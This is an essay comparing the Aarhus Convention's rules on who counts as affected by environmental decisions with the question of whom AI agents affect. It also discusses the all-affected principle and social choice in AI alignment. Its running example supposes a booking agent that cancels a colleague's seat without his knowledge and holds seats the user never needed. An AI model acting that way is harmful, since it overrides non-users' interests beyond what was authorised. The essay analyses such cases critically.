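# Which third parties an AI system should count as affected by its actions: lessons from environmental law and the Aarhus Convention

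## People affected by decisions they take no part in

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task for someone without waiting for approval at each step. People use agents to write software, fill in forms, send messages and manage travel, and much of that work affects other people. Suppose Anna asks an agent to cut the cost of a trip she has booked for herself and her colleague Ben, and the agent cancels Ben's seat. The agent had Anna's permission, but Ben never saw the request, has no account with the service, and may not learn about the cancellation until he gets to the airport.

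Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that the person who gives permission is often not the person who needs a remedy. Their example is a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel.

Decisions affected people who took no part in them long before AI. When a public authority lets a company build an incinerator, the two discuss the plans, but the people downwind breathe the emissions. Environmental lawyers have had to work out which of those people the authority must inform, listen to and answer to. The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), provides one of the most developed sets of answers.

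### Four questions about one cancelled seat

It is tempting to ask simply whether Ben is an "affected party" and leave it there. But that runs together four questions, and they can have different answers:

1. Do his interests count at all when someone decides what to do?
2. Must anyone find him and tell him?
3. How much do his interests weigh against Anna's wish to save money?
4. May he challenge the outcome, and before whom?

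Ben's interests plainly count, and he is easy to find because his name is on the booking. But he may have no way to complain if the travel company deals only with the customer who paid.

Ben's daughter, whom he was flying to see, also loses something real when he loses his seat, so she counts as affected too. But the booking doesn't mention her, and nobody could reasonably expect an agent to trace her. A passengers' association loses nothing, yet a legal system might well let it bring the complaint on behalf of people like Ben.

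Informing and consulting people also doesn't settle how much weight their interests should get. The company could write to Ben, invite his objection, read it carefully and still cancel. Depending on the circumstances, that might be the right decision, because Ben's interests can count without giving him a veto.

The word "standing" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In philosophy, someone has *moral standing* if their interests count in their own right, which is the first question. In law, someone has *standing* if they may bring a challenge before a court or other review body, which is the fourth question. Ben's daughter has moral standing but probably no legal standing.

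### Principals, non-users and overseers

A *principal* is a person or organisation whose instructions an AI system acts on. Anna is a principal, and so is the travel company that runs the agent (the operator), because it sets the limits on what the agent can do for her. A *non-user* is someone who does not operate the system but whom it reaches through the information it processes, its outputs or its actions. Ben and his daughter are non-users.

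An *overseer* is anyone with authority over how the system behaves or whether it goes into use. The three main kinds are the developer who builds the system, the deployer who uses it in a product or service, and the regulator who sets rules for both. These roles overlap with the earlier ones. For example, the travel company is a principal when it instructs the agent and an overseer when it decides which bookings the agent can handle.

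Ben is worse off when Anna supervises the agent less closely. If she had watched every step, she might have noticed his name on the cancellation screen, but the agent is useful to her largely because she does not have to watch. Shi and DiFranzo call this the reduced-supervision paradox. The less the user watches, the more depends on the safeguards around the model: what it may access or change, what record it leaves, where someone can stop it, who checks the result and how anyone can undo it.

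They also tried to measure how much of this an outsider can see. They reviewed 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers, and noted which arrangements each made clear. Forty clearly described the tools an agent acts through, and 37 clearly described logs or monitoring. Only six clearly placed a checkpoint before a consequential action, and only two clearly described a way to repair the damage. Just one clearly provided for *contestability*, meaning that a user or affected person can challenge an action and obtain review, and it was a general work on designing contestable AI, not about a particular running agent. Thirty of the 63 clearly acknowledged effects on third parties, but the documents seldom described what someone like Ben can do about those effects.

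The sample behind these numbers is not representative, because Shi and DiFranzo picked documents for their detail. They also report no check by an independent second coder. A company may run a good complaints desk that its public documents never mention. The audit measures only what is visible from outside, though that is roughly all Ben can see too.

It is also unclear which overseer the affected person should blame. A model's provider may document its safeguards, as Shi and DiFranzo note, while the deployer gives the agent credentials that grant too much access. A policy team may require human approval, while the interface requests it only after the payment has gone through.

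### Why environmental law

Pollution affects many people, most of whom the polluter could not name. When an authority decides whether to allow it, nobody knows exactly who will suffer or how badly. Legal rules developed for a few identifiable parties handle this poorly. *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations* gives an example from the EU courts. Private applicants can qualify to challenge an EU measure directly by belonging to a closed group whose members were identifiable when the EU adopted the measure. Environmental harm is so diffuse that the people who suffer it almost never belong to such a group.

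AI agents create similar confusion because they take very large numbers of actions, many of them small, and affect people whom neither the principal nor the developer has met. The similarity may be limited, since a public authority issues a permit for a power station after a formal procedure, whereas an agent can cancel a seat in seconds for a private customer.

### The Aarhus Convention

States adopted the Convention in Aarhus, Denmark, on 25 June 1998, and it entered into force on 30 October 2001. Day counts 48 parties in *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance*. The EU and all its member states are parties, and most of the others are also in Europe or Central Asia. Uzbekistan acceded in March 2025, according to *Uzbekistan* (2025), a formal United Nations notice to the parties.

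Most environmental treaties are promises between states. Parties to the Aarhus Convention, however, owe their obligations to the public, as UNECE's official but non-binding guide, *The Aarhus Convention* (2014), explains. Those obligations fall into three groups, which lawyers call pillars.

Articles 4 and 5 of the Aarhus Convention cover access to information. Anyone may ask a public authority for environmental information without stating an interest. The authority normally has a month to answer, or two if the request is large and complicated, and it may refuse only on grounds the Convention lists. Authorities must also publish some information without waiting for a request. Articles 6 to 8 cover public participation in decisions. Article 9 covers access to justice, which means the chance to go before a court or another independent body when an authority mishandles a request for information,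 when it breaks the rules on participation, or when an authority or a private person breaks national environmental law.

The participation rules depend on the kind of decision. The table follows the wording in the UK Government's *Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (2005).

| Article | Kind of decision | What the authority must do |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Permits for specific activities, such as oil refineries, nuclear power stations and large combustion plants | Inform the public concerned early, accept comments, take "due account" of the outcome and publish its reasons |
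| 7 | Plans and programmes relating to the environment | Let the public take part in the preparation and take "due account" of the outcome |
| 7 | Policies relating to the environment | "Endeavour" to provide opportunities to take part, to the extent appropriate |
| 8 | Regulations and other generally applicable binding rules | "Strive to promote" participation and take the result into account "as far as possible" |

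The duties weaken as the decision becomes more general. A ministry that drafts rules for every refinery in the country affects far more people than an authority that permits one refinery, but it owes each of them less than the authority owes that refinery's neighbours. A similar distinction may matter for AI, where cancelling one booking looks a little like granting a permit, and a developer's rules for how all its agents treat bookings look more like the general rules covered by Article 8.

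The Convention also gives different rights to different groups. "The public" means everyone, while "the public concerned" means, roughly, people whom a decision affects or is likely to affect, or who have an interest in it. A woman who lives abroad, far from a proposed refinery, may ask the authority for its emissions figures, whatever her reasons or nationality. The authority need not notify her about the permit unless she belongs to the public concerned, and a court may require her to show something further before it hears her challenge. The drafters therefore answered several of the four questions separately.

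### The Compliance Committee

National courts apply the Convention, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (the EU's highest court) interprets it as part of EU law. The Convention also has its own complaints body, the Compliance Committee, which the Meeting of the Parties set up in October 2002. The Meeting, an assembly of all the states and organisations that have joined the Convention, now takes place every four years.

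Ryall (2019), in *The Aarhus Convention*, gives the fullest account of how the Committee works. It is an insider's account, since she was then its vice-chair and later became its chair. Nine lawyers and legal academics sit on the Committee in a personal capacity, without representing their governments. A case can begin in several ways:

- A member of the public or an organisation sends a "communication" alleging that a party has broken the Convention.
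- A party makes a submission about another party, or about itself.
- The Convention's secretariat refers a matter.
- The Committee takes up an issue on its own initiative.

Members of the public bring nearly all of the Committee's cases. When Ryall wrote, the Committee had received more than 150 communications from them, three submissions from parties and no referrals.

After considering a case, the Committee issues *findings*, its conclusions on whether the party complied. If the party did not comply, the Committee normally makes recommendations too. In a 2008 case, a Spanish authority had charged €2.05 for each photocopied page of environmental information. The Committee found the price unreasonable, and Spain therefore in breach of Article 4. The Meeting of the Parties endorsed the finding in 2011. The Meeting may also advise a party, caution it, or suspend its special rights and privileges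 under the Convention.

None of this gives the person who complained a remedy. Ryall quotes a former chair, Veit Koester, who called the procedure "a forward-looking mechanism, not a redress mechanism". Martins (2026), writing for an environmental campaign group in *Aarhus Convention*, reports a record caseload and complaints that take years. She blames governments that have held back their voluntary contributions. The Council of the European Union's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025) confirms that money was short, putting the amount then available for 2026 at around 20,000 US dollars.

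A finding by the Committee does not, on its own, bind a party as a court judgment would. Article 15 provides only for arrangements of a "non-confrontational, non-judicial and consultative nature". *Non-Judicial, Advisory, Yet Impactful?* (2020) describes the traditional view that the Committee's rulings are soft law, though some scholars have moved away from it.

The stronger legal argument relies on the Meeting of the Parties endorsing a finding. Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to take account of what the parties have later agreed about a treaty's meaning, whether expressly or through their practice. The Meeting has almost always decided by consensus. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg argue that when it endorses a finding, the states have in effect agreed how to read the text, which makes the finding relevant to later interpretation. Ryall reports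 that this view is settled in the literature. If this view is right, much of a finding's legal force comes from the states' agreement, and a state that dislikes a finding has a reason to withhold its agreement.

In November 2025 the UK did so. The Committee had criticised it for failing to ensure routine public consultation on draft environmental legislation and, in a long-running complaint, for the prohibitive cost of going to court. Day, like Barritt and Leino-Sandberg, reports that the UK wanted to postpone all findings against all parties until the next ordinary meeting, four years later. The Council instead reports that the EU and its member states proposed postponing only the findings that had arrived shortly before the meeting, and only until an extraordinary session in 2026. In the end, the Meeting postponed only the decision on the UK.

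The UK also reserved its position on any new interpretation that might arise from the decisions on other parties. It would have had little reason to do so if it thought endorsement made no legal difference. Two weeks earlier, the minister responsible had described the Committee's role to Parliament as "making recommendations to promote compliance" (Creagh, 2025, *Aarhus Convention*).

Other parties resisted before the UK did. The Meeting endorsed every finding until 2017, when it failed to reach consensus on a finding that the EU gave the public too little access to its courts, and postponed the matter to 2021. At the 2021 meeting the EU insisted on postponing a second finding, about state aid, according to ClientEarth, an environmental law charity. At about the same time Belarus resisted a decision against it, so the Meeting voted instead of deciding by consensus. Belarus left the Convention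 in 2022.

Findings still change what governments do. In 2021 the EU amended its Aarhus legislation in response to a finding whose endorsement it had delayed four years earlier. According to *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations*, the EU's Court of Justice reads the Convention's rules on access to national courts much as the Committee does, but without relying directly on the Committee's interpretation. A finding is therefore good evidence of what the Convention means, and better evidence once the Meeting has endorsed it, but parties can still dispute it in a way they could not dispute a binding judgment.

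## The principle that everyone affected should count

The Aarhus Convention lets a refinery's neighbours comment on its permit because the decision affects them. Political philosophers call the more general idea, that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it, the *all-affected principle*. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle its modern form in 1970. He thought it was very likely the best general rule for deciding whom a democracy should include, but he immediately raised doubts about it. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

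Dahl was thinking about governments, but Fung and Gray report that other writers extend the principle to companies, charities and individuals. Only these wider versions could cover Anna and her booking agent.

### From consideration to a say

The argument for the principle has four steps:

1. People's interests matter morally.
2. A decision can set back the interests of people who took no part in it.
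3. So whoever makes the decision owes those people consideration.
4. So whoever makes the decision owes them a say.

Stilz points out in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* that almost every moral view accepts step 3, including views on which our only duties are to respect other people's rights and not to harm them. Step 4 is contested. A benevolent monarch might study his subjects' interests, let them have advocates and listen to their pleas, but they would still have no power over his decisions.

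People defend step 4 in two main ways. Some argue that having a say protects people, because those with something at stake can speak up for themselves. Others argue that running people's lives without giving them any influence is disrespectful, however kindly you do it.

A vote may not protect the people affected by a decision, because others can outvote them. Stilz imagines factories in Peru whose smoke drifts into Bolivia. If 30 million Peruvians and 10 million Bolivians vote together on emissions, and nearly all the Peruvians want to protect their factory jobs, the Bolivians will lose the vote and the smoke will continue. An international commission that gave the Bolivians no vote might protect them better if it heard their case and let them appeal.

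In *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, Lagerspetz (2015) argues that people whose lives are significantly affected by a decision usually have a right to be heard, which is more than having their interests considered but less than having a vote. Depending on the setting, this could mean a right to information, to consultation, or to complain, appeal or sue. The Aarhus Convention provides much the same rights.

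Moral standing belongs in step 3 and the right to take part in step 4. Babies, animals and people not yet born have moral standing but cannot take part in decisions. *Defining the demos* uses this to object to the all-affected principle, arguing that only agents can vote and that not everyone with interests is an agent. It proposes limiting what a group may do to outsiders, without giving them a vote.

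For Ben, that might mean a rule that the agent never cancels another person's seat. Nobody would have to consult him. The rule would work for him unless he wanted to cancel, and the agent could learn that only by asking him.

### Why the circle keeps growing

Giving everyone affected a say requires working out who they are. In a 2007 article, "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives", the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that we cannot simply include the people whom a decision actually affects. As Lagerspetz explains in his account of the argument, who those people are often depends on what is decided.

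Suppose two more colleagues, Chloe and Dev, join the trip, and Anna's agent finds three ways to save the same amount of money.

| Option | Who loses | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel Ben's seat | Ben | The trip |
| Move Chloe to a cheaper flight | Chloe | A night's sleep |
| Move Dev to a cheaper hotel | Dev | Two hours a day in traffic |

If the agent cancels Ben's seat, Ben is the only loser, so only Ben should have had a say. But Ben would have cancelled Chloe's flight or Dev's hotel instead. Chloe or Dev would then have been the one who should have had the say, and would have passed the loss on again. The method never settles on anyone, because who should decide depends on the outcome of the decision.

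The natural fix is to include everyone whom any of the options might affect. That brings in Ben, Chloe and Dev, but it is hard to limit the group to them. Anna could have held the meeting by video, and the hotel would have lost three guests, or she could have spent the travel budget on something else. Any money or time spent on one thing could have been spent on another, so almost everyone has a possible interest in almost every decision. Goodin accepted this and concluded that, in principle, almost every person on Earth should have "a vote on virtually everything", in almost every country. He agreed that this was not feasible and suggested looking for workable arrangements that come close to it.

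Lagerspetz thinks Goodin's reading defeats the purpose of the principle, which people liked because they hoped it would show where to draw the boundaries of a decision-making group. On that reading the ideal has no boundaries, so anyone who needs a workable boundary must find it some other way. The largest feasible group is not necessarily the next best thing, since the reasons against asking the whole world may also be reasons against asking a whole country.

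In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius defends the all-affected principle by distinguishing an ideal from a method for making decisions. Utilitarians want to maximise well-being, but they don't calculate the effects of every act. They follow rules of thumb and judge those rules by the ideal. The all-affected principle could be used to judge decision rules in the same way. Lagerspetz replies that utilitarians can at least measure how close they are to their ideal using a single quantity. The all-affected principle is one requirement among many, so it is much less clear what counts as coming close.

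Goodin also argued that including too many people does no harm. Suppose a decision affects a thousand people, and a million unaffected people vote on it too. If people vote only according to their interests, the million will in effect vote at random, their votes will cancel out, and the thousand will decide the outcome. Lagerspetz objects that real voters also act on prejudice and on mistaken ideas of their interests.

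Random votes also don't reliably cancel out. If a million unaffected people vote by tossing fair coins, the gap between the two sides has a standard deviation of 1,000 votes, the size of the whole affected group. If that group split 600 to 400, the coin-tossers would overturn its choice about 42% of the time. Even if all 1,000 members agreed, the group would lose about 16% of the time.

Other philosophers have tried to stop the expansion earlier. Owen (2012) defends the "actually affected" version against Goodin in *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos*. In *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, Hultin Rosenberg (2020) takes a middle position and includes everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take.

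Hultin Rosenberg writes about states, but the idea carries over to agents quite well. If Anna's agent can change only this one booking, the people who count as affected are Ben, Chloe, Dev and perhaps a few others. If the travel company lets the agent rearrange every passenger on the plane, more people count. The drawback is that this approach leaves out people whom nobody could have foreseen. They still have moral standing and may deserve a remedy afterwards, but the agent would not have to find them before acting.

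### Only the people a decision binds

The main rival is the *all-subjected principle*, which gives a say only to people bound by a decision, such as those who must obey a law. Olympe de Gouges relied on this idea during the French Revolution when she argued that if women had the right to mount the scaffold, they should also have the right to enter the legislature.

If only the people a law binds count, you can know in advance who they are. But a Peruvian emissions permit does not bind the Bolivians downwind, so this principle leaves out the people the smoke harms. It also covers more people than it seems to. Goodin (2024), in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, notes that states claim the right to punish people anywhere in the world for counterfeiting their currency or plotting terrorism. A great many foreigners are therefore subject to at least some of their laws.

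Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, sympathetically reconstruct the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone bound by a decision, but still find serious difficulties with it. They suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle, so that being bound by a decision is one way of being affected by it.

Anna's agent makes no laws and binds nobody, so the all-subjected principle gives Ben no claim. The principle would apply more strongly if a benefits office let an AI system decide who must repay money, because the people told to repay would have to comply.

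### The rejected suitors

The best-known attack on step 4 comes from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice will greatly affect all four, but nobody would suggest that the five should vote on whom she marries. In another example, the conductor Arturo Toscanini's orchestra depended on him to make money. Most of the musicians would probably have ended up in worse jobs if Toscanini retired, but they had no right to a say in his decision. Similarly, people who borrow your bus for a year and come to depend on it don't get a say in whether you take it back.

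In each case someone already has the right to decide. Nozick thought that if we set aside those decisions, and the acts that violate people's rights anyway, there might be no decisions left in which others could claim a say. But he did not deny that the person deciding should consider the effects on others, so he disputed only step 4, not step 3.

One reply is to count only the most important interests. Mark Warren, a political theorist, limits the principle to interests in developing and governing one's own life. This excludes someone who cannot get into a new film. Stilz answers that marrying the person you love is surely such an interest, so suitors would still get a say in whether the person they love marries them.

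A better reply is that some decisions should not go to a vote. Goodin himself accepts a private sphere that majorities may not intrude on. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, separates the question of who belongs to the deciding group from the question of which issues that group may decide. The suitors' story raises the second question. Stilz objects that once we set aside everything that individuals, universities and self-governing peoples may decide alone, a theory of their rights determines who may decide what, and the all-affected principle adds little.

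That is a serious objection, but it works best where the rights are already clear, as with the woman's right to choose her own husband. Whether a company may send smoke over its neighbours' gardens is much less clear, and is part of what an authority must decide when it considers a permit.

Whether the decision is Anna's alone depends on whose seat is cancelled and who paid for it. If Anna cancels her own seat and Ben has to travel alone, he is like a suitor: she should consider him, but the decision is hers. If Ben paid for his seat and the agent cancelled it, the agent gave up something that didn't belong to Anna. If Anna bought Ben's seat as a favour, Nozick's bus example suggests that she may take it back, unless she had promised it to him.

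### Giving more influence to those with more at stake

Perhaps the suitors example seems absurd only because everyone in it gets an equal vote. Some philosophers would scale each person's influence to what they stand to gain or lose. Lagerspetz describes an awkward precedent, local elections in Sweden and Finland that gave each voter between 1 and 100 votes depending on the tax he paid. Defenders of such systems argued that public decisions had a greater effect on people with more property.

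Giving people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them does not solve the problem of the woman choosing among suitors. She would get the most influence and each suitor would get a little, but Stilz doubts that the suitors should get any.

It also requires someone to measure the stakes. If the agent asks Ben, Chloe and Dev how much they would mind on a scale of one to ten, each has a reason to say ten. One remedy is to give everyone the same budget of points to spend over a year, so that spending heavily on one issue leaves less for the next. Goodin prefers to give everyone one vote for representatives who decide a wide range of matters, in the hope that each person's stakes roughly balance out over time. Both remedies work only if the same people face many decisions together, and Ben may come across Anna's agent only once.

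Lagerspetz raises the deeper problem that to weight votes by stakes, people must already agree on whose interests a decision affects, how badly, and what a fair balance would be. In politics, people usually disagree about those things.

### Four ways to lose out

Part of the trouble is that "affected" covers very different complaints. Miklosi, in *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* (2012), argues that people who use the principle to argue for global democracy do not say clearly enough what is wrong with being affected. A person can be affected in at least four ways, and they do not all support the same claim.

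A *welfare setback* makes someone's life go worse. The musicians in Toscanini's orchestra are the hard case, because his retirement sets them back severely but violates nobody's rights. He owes them consideration, which might mean enough notice to look for other work, but it is difficult to see why he would owe them a vote on whether he retires.

A *rights violation* means treating someone in a way that they had a claim against, even if it doesn't leave them worse off. Suppose the agent reads Ben's private messages without his permission, learns that he would prefer a later flight, and books one for him. Ben gains, but he still has a complaint, which we would miss if we counted only setbacks to welfare. Consulting him before reading the messages would not have been enough, because the agent needed his permission. He therefore had a veto over the reading of his messages, even if he had none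 over the flight.

Someone may also have a *mere preference* about what others do. Lagerspetz gives the example of a religious fundamentalist who feels harmed by the thought that his neighbours may be having homosexual relationships. His distress may be real, but if it counted, intolerant people would gain power over everyone else's private lives. A harder case is a man who never visits a particular marsh but wants it to survive. His own life may be no worse if a developer drains it, but his preference isn't about someone else's private life, and environmental groups spend much of their time defending places that most of their members will never see. Whether a preference should count seems to depend on what it is about as well as how strong it is.

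*Competitive loss* happens when someone else gets what you wanted. Stilz notes that the 35,315 applicants Harvard rejected in 2016 outnumbered its current students and faculty. If they could vote on admissions, they would probably vote themselves in. She thinks Harvard owes them a fair contest but no say in admissions, and that it may not reject anyone because of race. AI agents make fairness harder to judge. Suppose Anna's agent reserves the last ten seats on a flight while it compares prices, then releases nine of them after other travellers have given up. None of those travellers had a right to a seat, but the agent did more than beat them to one, because it held nine seats that Anna never needed.

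### Deciding whose values an AI system follows

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that developers cannot avoid these arguments by building a system that follows the values of society as a whole. He discusses two such proposals. *Coherent extrapolated volition*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2004, would have a very powerful AI system work out what people would want if they were as smart as the system. *Bottom-up ethics* would have a system learn its values from the people and surroundings it encounters, somewhat as a child does. Both are forms of *social choice*, which means deriving a group decision from individuals' views, and Baum argues that each requires three decisions.

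The designers must first decide on *standing*, by which Baum means whose values go into the process, not legal or moral standing. His example is a self-driving car that can travel fast, which suits its occupants, or more slowly, which saves energy and pollutes less. He cites a study in which energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on the car's programming. If the car learns how to drive from its occupants, its designers have denied standing to everyone else, including the people who breathe the exhaust.

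*Measurement* is how the designers find out what those people value. For example, an environmentalist may drive fast but believe that people should drive slowly. A car designed to match how she drives will go faster than one designed to follow what she says when asked.

*Aggregation* is the way the designers combine the results, and a sensible method can fail even with a small group. Suppose Anna's agent lets Ben, Chloe and Dev vote on its three options: cancelling Ben's seat, moving Chloe's flight or changing Dev's hotel. Each wants most to avoid the loss. Between the other two people, Ben would rather it fell on Chloe, Chloe would rather it fell on Dev, and Dev would rather it fell on Ben. Different majorities then prefer cancelling the seat to moving the flight, moving the flight to changing the hotel, and changing the hotel to cancelling the seat. Whichever option the agent picks, two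 of the three would have preferred the same alternative. This is Condorcet's paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

Baum argues that even if an AI system decides who should have standing by consulting people, it must start with a list of people to consult. Similarly, men made the decision that first gave women the vote in the United States and elsewhere. Democratic theorists call this the boundary problem, and Arrhenius illustrates it with Northern Ireland. A vote on a peace treaty could include Northern Ireland alone, the whole island of Ireland or the whole United Kingdom, and if a referendum were held to choose between them, someone would first have to decide who could vote in it.

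Baum's argument implies that a car company that ignores people beside the road has made a choice about standing, even if it never discussed one. Some such choices are better justified than others. The company can also count those people without consulting them. As Baum notes, designers can build in a fixed ethical view, such as a concern for everyone's welfare, instead of surveying what people think. The car would then give weight to the health of a pedestrian's lungs without giving her a say in how it drives. The designers would still have to decide whose welfare counted.

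These choices are easy to overlook. Baum and Slavkovik find in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that efforts to align AI systems with human values tend to rely on combining different people's views, often implicitly. For example, a developer that trains a model on ratings from paid reviewers has given those reviewers standing in Baum's sense. Ben has standing only if he is one of them.

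## Who is concerned by a decision under the Aarhus Convention

The designers of a self-driving car choose whose welfare counts, even if they never discuss it. The states that negotiated the Aarhus Convention discussed this question and defined two groups in Article 2, "the public" in Article 2(4) and the smaller "public concerned" in Article 2(5). Someone outside the smaller group still has many rights under the Convention, but cannot use its main route for challenging a permit in court.

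### Everyone belongs to the public

Article 2(4) covers "natural persons" (human beings) and "legal persons" (companies and other bodies that can hold rights of their own). It sets no further test, so a schoolchild, a tourist and an oil company all belong to the public.

The definition also includes associations, organisations and groups "in accordance with national legislation or practice". Most organisations are legal persons and would qualify without this clause, so UNECE's guide concludes that it must refer to groups without legal personality, such as a few neighbours who meet to oppose a road. States may set conditions for such groups, as long as the conditions fit the Convention's aim of broad access.

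According to the guide, an authority has not informed "the public" just by informing one person, even though the term means "one or more" persons. Each person holds the rights individually, so an authority may not consult one well-known organisation and turn everyone else away. Countries that used to hear the public only through chosen representatives have to change that practice under the Convention.

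Occasionally it is unclear whether a body belongs to the public or to the state. Scottish community councils have statutory duties in planning and licensing, which makes them look like a branch of local government. The Compliance Committee still classed them as members of the public because the councillors were volunteers who spoke for their communities and had no power to make regulatory decisions. *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee (2004-2014)* (Andrusevych and Kern, 2016) reproduces the findings.

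### Which rights belong to which group

The table follows the Convention's text, which the EU published with the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 17 February 2005* (2005).

| Right | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Request environmental information (Article 4) | Anyone, without stating an interest |
| Receive a warning of an imminent threat (Article 5(1)) | Members of the public who may be affected |
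| Receive early notice of a permit application (Article 6(2)) | The public concerned |
| See the application file free of charge (Article 6(6)) | The public concerned |
| Comment on the application (Article 6(7)) | Anyone |
| Learn the decision and the reasons for it (Article 6(9)) | Anyone |
| Take part in preparing a plan or programme (Article 7) | The public that the authority identifies |
| Comment on draft rules (Article 8) | Anyone, directly or through consultative bodies |
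| Challenge the permit (Article 9(2)) | The public concerned, subject to further conditions |

The right to comment on a permit extends beyond the people concerned by the decision. For example, a woman who lives abroad, far from a proposed refinery, may send the authority her objections.

Her access to information is also almost as good. She can ask for the documents in the application file, but she may have to wait for them and pay a reasonable charge.

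### "Affected or likely to be affected"

A person belongs to the public concerned if a decision affects her or is likely to, or if she has an interest in it. According to UNECE's guide, the drafters combined two approaches that different legal systems already used. The Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty on projects that cause environmental harm across borders, relied on whether people were affected, while many national systems relied on whether they had an interest.

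Who is affected by a project depends mostly on the kind of project. In the guide's examples, the public concerned by a pipeline usually numbers in the thousands, while for a nuclear power station authorities may count several hundred thousand people in several countries. The Committee has likewise observed that a tannery or a slaughterhouse may affect fewer people than a nuclear plant.

"Likely to be affected" matters more in practice than "affected", because the authority decides before anyone builds anything. In a case about Hinkley Point C, a British nuclear power station whose approval worried people in Germany, the Compliance Committee explained that a plant may affect people through its normal operation, through an accident, or both. The effects that count include damage to property and health, as well as less measurable effects, such as those on quality of life. *Case Law of the Aarhus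 Convention Compliance Committee 2004-2025* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026) collects the main passages.

The Committee had an easy case in Kazakhstan, where it counted the residents along the route of a planned power line among the public concerned without asking what each of them stood to lose.

### Legal and factual interests

"Having an interest" has caused more argument, because lawyers in countries such as Austria, Germany and Poland distinguish two kinds. A person has a *legal interest* when the law protects what she stands to lose, and a *factual interest* when she stands to lose something real that the law gives her no right to keep. If a refinery would pollute a river, a farmer with a right to draw water from it has a legal interest, while someone who likes to swim there may have only a factual one.

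In those countries, people with only a factual interest do not normally get full procedural rights. According to UNECE's guide, Article 2(5) covers both kinds of interest and gives the farmer and the swimmer the same status when an authority decides on a permit. The guide's main reason is that the article does not require anyone to show a legal interest. The guide also contrasts this wording with the stricter tests of "sufficient interest" that national laws often use.

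Another reason to read "interest" as covering more than legal interests is that the narrower meaning would add little to the rest of the definition, since a project that may damage the farmer's rights is already likely to affect him.

Article 2(5) ends by providing that environmental organisations "shall be deemed to have an interest". A government could argue that this clause would be unnecessary if everyone who cared about a river already had an interest in it. According to the guide, however, the drafters included the clause because some countries had not traditionally accepted environmental organisations as concerned, and they wanted to make sure that those countries would. The ordinary test also fits organisations poorly, because an organisation cannot physically use a river or inhale smoke.

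The Committee has stressed that it does not have to follow the guide, but it reached the same conclusion in the Hinkley Point case. It found that the public concerned includes people with "a mere factual interest", such as bird watchers who want nests left intact and anglers who want to keep fishing. The Meeting of the Parties has endorsed all the findings that Schneider and Andrusevych collect, so this reading has more support than the guide alone provides.

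### What the deeming clause does

Under the clause, an organisation that promotes environmental protection and meets any requirements in national law does not have to prove that it has an interest. States may not set these requirements however they like.

"Promoting environmental protection" is a broad phrase. The guide would include an organisation that represents people worried about water-borne diseases, because the Convention's concept of the environment covers human health where pollution may harm it. In a case about Armenia, the Committee added that an organisation can show its purpose in several ways, including through its statutes and activities.

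The clause does not apply to individuals. A retired biologist who has spent thirty years protecting a marsh must still show that a decision about the marsh may affect her or that she has an interest in the decision, while an organisation founded last year might not have to if it meets the national requirements.

### The Czech Republic and people without property

The Committee's clearest finding against a narrow definition concerns the Czech Republic. Czech law let the public take part widely in the *environmental impact assessment*, the study of a project's likely effects that comes before a permit. But in the land-use and building decisions that followed, individuals could take part only if the project directly affected their property rights. The law also limited what environmental organisations could do after the assessment.

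In its defence, the Czech government argued that the later decisions took the results of the assessment into account, so the public's views were still considered. It also said that the authorities interpreted property rights generously and included the owners of quite distant land and buildings.

The Committee rejected both arguments in 2012, in findings that Andrusevych and Kern quote. It replied to the first that people must be able to see and comment on whatever determines the final building decision, and that they may comment on every aspect of a project, including non-environmental ones. An early consultation about pollution therefore could not replace a later one about the layout of the site, for example. The second argument failed because, however many owners the authorities included, they still left out people whose stake was something other than property.

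The Committee accepted that a tenant's connection with a home comes through its owner. But someone who has rented or will rent a flat for many years has much the same interest in clean air and quiet as an owner does. Even short-term tenants may be affected, so the Committee concluded that tenants should "generally" belong to the public concerned and have the same rights as its other members. The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions, perhaps for someone who rents a flat for a week.

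Although the dispute was about a definition, the Committee found a breach of Article 6(3), which requires enough time for the public to prepare and take part effectively. It reasoned that people whom the authorities shut out halfway through cannot take part effectively in the whole decision.

The findings led to a substantial reform of Czech participation rules in the mid-2010s. Arnika, a Czech environmental organisation, reports that a 2017 amendment to the Building Act fundamentally weakened participation again. With a few exceptions, the amendment excluded associations from environmental proceedings about projects too small to need an impact assessment.

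### People and organisations in other countries

Article 3(9) requires authorities to respect the Convention's rights without discriminating by citizenship, nationality or domicile. For organisations and companies, authorities must not discriminate by where they have their registered seat or main activities. Pollution crosses borders, and governments may otherwise be tempted to hear only their own residents.

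Neither definition in Article 2 mentions nationality, so the drafters could have omitted an explicit rule against discrimination by nationality. UNECE's guide explains that they included one for emphasis, partly because some countries had a history of refusing information to foreigners. Several negotiating states resisted the principle, which made the majority more insistent. The rule can also protect local people if their government treats foreigners better.

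Article 3(9) holds foreigners to the same test as residents. A woman in Portugal must be affected by a Spanish power station or have an interest in it, just as a woman in Spain must. Living across the border does not itself count against her, though distance can, because it may mean that the plant cannot harm her.

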